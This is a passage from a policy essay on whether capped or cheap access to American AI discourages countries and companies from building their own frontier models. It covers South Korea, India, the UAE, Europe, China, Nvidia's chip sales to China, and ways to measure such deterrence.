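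Capped access may have prompted this project, since Anthropic at first kept Mythos mostly to American organisations and an ally announced its own project six months later. But Mythos also showed how much a frontier model could do, which would have made owning one more attractive even if Anthropic had sold it to everybody. The officials cited the pace of progress and cyber-attacks, not the terms of access. I doubt anyone outside the ministry could say how much each consideration mattered.

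South Korea could also afford the project more easily than before. Demand for AI has made its memory-chip companies very profitable, and AsiaOne's *South Korea's Lee vows to make bold AI investment* (2026) reports that the government expects its deficit to shrink from 3.9 per cent of GDP to 0.1 per cent in 2027. A country can start building because it has become richer, even if its access to AI has not worsened.

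The older competition continues, and its two finalists may join the frontier project. The ministry wants staff and technology from the first programme to support the second. European telephone companies mostly stopped at the cheaper stages of the ladder of investment, but South Korea seems to be moving on to the more expensive ones. A small national model may therefore matter to a supplier after all, if the country behind it has money and engineers.

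### India, the Emirates and Europe

Only China, of the builders in this table, lacks official access to the main American services.

| Builder | Public money | Distance from the frontier | Official reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) proposed for the frontier project | National models well behind; new target is the best Chinese open models | Cyber threats, national security, scientific problems |
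| India | 10,372 crore rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years for its whole AI mission | Far behind | Technological self-reliance, wider access to AI |
| United Arab Emirates | No single figure; much of the money passes through state-linked companies | Far behind with its own models | Economic diversification, leadership in AI by 2031 |
| France and the EU | About €2.5 billion from the France 2030 plan; about €20 billion in EU commitments for very large data centres | Mistral, a private French company, is closest but behind | Technological sovereignty, competitiveness |
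| China | A 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) national AI fund set up in 2025, besides much larger company spending | Months behind | World leadership by 2030, self-reliance |

India has 11 projects in the CNAS count, more than any other country, but their funding is small. When the cabinet approved the mission in 2024, it set aside about a fifth of the money, roughly $240 million over five years, for the centre that develops Indian models. That is about half the projected cost of a single leading training run in 2025. The results include Param2 and models from the company Sarvam, all shown at a summit in Delhi in February 2026. There is little sign that India's programme would have become a frontier project without American access, because it never had the money for one.

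The United Arab Emirates has unusually good access to American AI. In May 2025 it and the United States announced Stargate UAE, a very large data centre with OpenAI as a partner. A few months later a state university and the company G42 released K2-Think, a national reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A close partner of the United States thus kept a cheap alternative to American services, based on a Chinese model.

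Europe has put most of its public AI money into computing. Abecassis and colleagues expect five European "gigafactories" to have more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. OpenEuroLLM, a joint effort to train open models in European languages, has a budget of only €37.4 million. Mistral has come much closer to the frontier, but it is funded mostly by private investors and wants to sell AI, so it belongs as much with the companies as with the states.

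### China and the other excluded countries

China has the only frontier projects outside the United States. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) says that independent measures place Kimi K3 within one generation of the best American models. These facts alone don't show that exclusion made China build.

Companies and institutes in China and South Korea were building large models before access to American ones mattered much to either country. The Chinese government announced in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. In May 2021 the South Korean company Naver presented a model with 204 billion parameters, and a month later a Beijing institute presented Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion.

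Beijing also restricts access to AI, blocking ChatGPT and requiring companies to register public AI services with the authorities. If OpenAI offered to serve China, the government would probably refuse or demand control over the models' answers.

None of the other excluded countries (Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria) has built a frontier model. Russian companies have built large models of their own, but these are well behind the leaders. China has more money, engineers and chips than these countries. According to a count reproduced by Abecassis and colleagues, China had computing power equal to 231,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, while the United States had 1,079,000 and the other six G7 countries together had 79,000.

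Exclusion may well have helped Chinese companies, but China would very likely have had frontier projects anyway. Its record is therefore weak evidence on whether an offer of access could deter a less committed country.

### Companies that stopped, and companies that didn't

Several start-ups have given up training large models. Character.AI, which makes role-playing chatbots, did so in 2024 after Google hired its founders. Its interim chief executive blamed the cost of training. 01.AI, a Chinese start-up, stopped training its largest models around the beginning of 2025 and turned to products based on models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Aleph Alpha, once Germany's main hope for a national model, moved in 2024 towards helping companies and ministries use AI, including other developers' models.

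These companies acted as the theory of entry deterrence predicts when building became too expensive and good substitutes were available, though no supplier had to make them a special offer. 01.AI's substitutes were open-weight models, which it could run and modify without a cap, so it is a better example of open models discouraging a project than of capped access doing so.

Apple may be an example of a company that bought AI instead of building it. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next generation of models on Google's Gemini. Press reports had put the price at about $1 billion a year, far less than a frontier project costs. But Apple said its AI features would keep running on its own devices and servers, so it got something closer to a licence than to ordinary access. Earlier reports also said Apple was still developing its own large model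 and hoped to replace Google's eventually. The agreement may have delayed Apple's project without ending it.

Microsoft had better access than any government is likely to get. It had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and could use OpenAI's models and much of the intellectual property behind them. In return, it had agreed not to pursue AGI independently. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has said the contract also limited the size of the models it could train. Microsoft still built smaller ones, and in August 2025 it released MAI-1-preview, which it had trained on about 15,000 H100 chips.

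On 28 October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI revised their contract so that Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 and became free to pursue AGI alone. Nine days later, Suleyman announced a "superintelligence" team at Microsoft. Microsoft's earlier promise not to build had probably held it back, since access alone did not. The revision was part of a larger deal that let OpenAI restructure, so a supplier may also trade away such a promise when it needs something from the customer.

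Amazon has similarly invested $8 billion in Anthropic while developing its own Nova models. Smaller customers also build their own models when their supplier competes with them. The programming tool Cursor relied heavily on Claude, and then Anthropic launched a rival product, Claude Code. Cursor released its own model in October 2025 and later built a version on one of Moonshot's open models.

A company that uses AI to make something else can treat access like any other purchase. But Microsoft, Amazon and Cursor sell AI, so if they rely on a supplier, a competitor sets their costs. Cheap capped access is unlikely to persuade them to stop building their own models unless it comes with an enforceable promise like Microsoft's, and they would want a lot in return.

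### Weaker chips for China

The United States has made China one capped offer, which was for hardware. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within American export limits. It has about 15 per cent of the H100's computing speed but slightly faster memory, so it is much better at running models than at training them. The Trump administration stopped the sales in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in August arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue.

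Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Programs written for Nvidia's chips are hard to move to other chips, and each Nvidia sale took one away from Huawei, its main Chinese rival. This is nearly textbook entry deterrence. Critics replied that Huawei couldn't make enough chips to meet demand anyway, so the sales would only give China more computing power.

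Beijing resisted. At the end of July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking features and "backdoors" in the H20. Nvidia denied the allegations. Officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and in September they told the largest companies to stop ordering another chip Nvidia had made for China. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remarks had insulted senior officials. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from about $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

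In December President Trump raised the cap and offered China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing speed, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. Chinese customs officers at first turned it away. By the end of January 2026 the Chinese government had reportedly approved purchases by several large companies, while considering whether to make them buy Chinese chips too. Beijing seems to have wanted the stronger chip where Chinese chipmakers could not match it, as long as those chipmakers kept their customers.

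Chinese AI chip production grew throughout. An American official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. By September, Huawei was reportedly planning to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. Revenue at Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, rose more than fortyfold in the first half of 2025, to about 2.9 billion yuan. The July offer did not cause this growth, much of which came earlier, but it did not stop the growth either.

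The episode is a poor test of whether a weaker product keeps customers dependent, because the companies wanted the chips but the government prevented most of them from buying. A supplier of capped AI could face the same obstacle if a government forbade its country's banks and hospitals to accept an offer they liked. The supplier would be wise not to describe its offer in public as a way of creating addicts.

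Offering chips is also riskier than offering access. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, an earlier chip that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market. Selling such chips may discourage a rival chip industry, but it also supplies the hardware for a competing AI project.

### Dependency, weakness or managed interdependence

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a country without frontier AI has to choose between "dependency" and "weakness". If it adopts American or Chinese systems, their owners can copy its data, withhold the best capabilities or cut it off. If it limits its use of them to avoid these risks, it falls behind in productivity, science and military power. They argue that open models don't solve the problem, because licences can restrict military use and governments may stop developers from publishing the most capable models. They also reject separate national projects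 as too expensive and duplicative. They propose instead that middle powers build a frontier system together.

The proposed joint project would be a problem for a supplier that wants few frontier projects if it added another developer, especially one with more money and talent than any member has alone. But if its members would otherwise have built separately, it would reduce the total number of frontier projects.

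Others think the choice is less stark. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, conclude that almost no country can be self-sufficient in AI, because minerals, energy, chips, data and skilled people come from all over the world. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government lists what it depends on at each stage, uses several suppliers, and insists on technical standards that let it switch between them. The Brookings Institution, which published the report, discloses that its donors include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, all of which have an interest in foreign governments continuing to buy from them. Belli (2026), who writes from a Brazilian research centre, takes a similar view in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, treating sovereignty as the capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI.

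Most governments practise something closer to managed interdependence than to either full self-reliance or full dependence. Ticino uses a Swiss model for confidential translation and foreign models for other work. Ukraine built its national model on Google's open-weight Gemma, and in its foreword to a Tony Blair Institute report, it describes sovereignty as "owning the adaptation layer". But dependence is still a danger for anyone who needs the newest closed model, as customers found in June 2026.

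American companies now sell "sovereign" products that are supposed to reduce this danger. A Stanford report finds that these products often let a country control where its systems run and whose law applies, but not the underlying technology (reported in Chang, 2026, *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*). In April 2026, the US government began taking applications for a programme that supports exports of complete AI packages. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) warns that the programme's success may depend on meeting foreign demands for sovereignty. Because the packages can include infrastructure as well as models, they also give other countries some of the means to build their own AI.

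Managed interdependence requires alternatives to switch to, and for many governments those are open-weight models. In January 2026, Llama accounted for 14 of the 36 foreign base models that national projects had disclosed. Meta has since said its newer Muse Spark is not suitable for open release in its current form, and consensusdrift reports signs that Alibaba is becoming more closed too. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, says the US administration is considering closer scrutiny of Chinese open models. But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July.

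If good open models became scarce, some governments would accept capped access and others would train their own models from scratch. consensusdrift sees the second response beginning in Europe, where newer projects have tended to train their own models instead of adapting Mistral's. So the end of open models, which a supplier might welcome for safety reasons, might lead to more projects training their own.

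### How to measure deterrence

Dozens of countries have not attempted a frontier project, perhaps because access persuaded them not to, or perhaps because they could never have afforded one. Cost and shortages of chips and talent keep countries out whatever the supplier offers, which makes access look more effective than it is. But a government may also pay for a model mainly out of national pride, and counting such projects makes access look useless.

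Counting frontier projects will not soon show which of these explanations is right, because there are too few possible builders. Suppose that ten states each have a 30 per cent chance of starting a frontier project in the next five years, and that an offer cuts this to 20 per cent. The expected number of projects falls from three to two. But even if the offer had no effect, there would be a 38 per cent chance of two or fewer projects.

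Budgets, chip orders and hiring would be more informative, because they change every year and a project can shrink or be delayed without being cancelled. The most useful figure would be what each state or company plans to spend on training its largest model, separate from spending on data centres, small language models and running other people's systems. CNAS already sorts projects into infrastructure, models and data. It could also record the size of the largest planned training run and when governments postpone or abandon one.

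We should compare potential builders that are alike except for their access. Suppose 20 countries get a better tier of access this year and 20 similar ones get it next year. If planned spending on frontier training rises from 100 to 130 in the first group and from 100 to 160 in the second, the better tier has apparently prevented an increase of 30. This inference holds only if planned spending was following the same trend in both groups beforehand. Suppliers usually admit their closest partners first, and those may be the countries least likely to build. When a supplier can't serve all its qualified applicants at once, it could avoid this problem by admitting them in random order.

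The June 2026 suspension allows another comparison, between governments and companies that relied heavily on Fable 5, or were about to, and those that used a different supplier. If fear of a cut-off drives building, the first group's spending plans should have risen more after June. CNAS's latest figures stop at the end of that month, and budgets take longer to change, so the 2027 budgets will be the first real evidence.

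Official papers can help explain individual decisions. A finance ministry considering a frontier model will usually compare it with buying access, and its estimates would show which price, cap or risk of a cut-off was decisive. Public speeches are less reliable, since ministers rarely admit to wanting a model for prestige. A supplier could also ask applicants what they would build without the offer, but applicants would have a strong reason to exaggerate if their answers affected the price.
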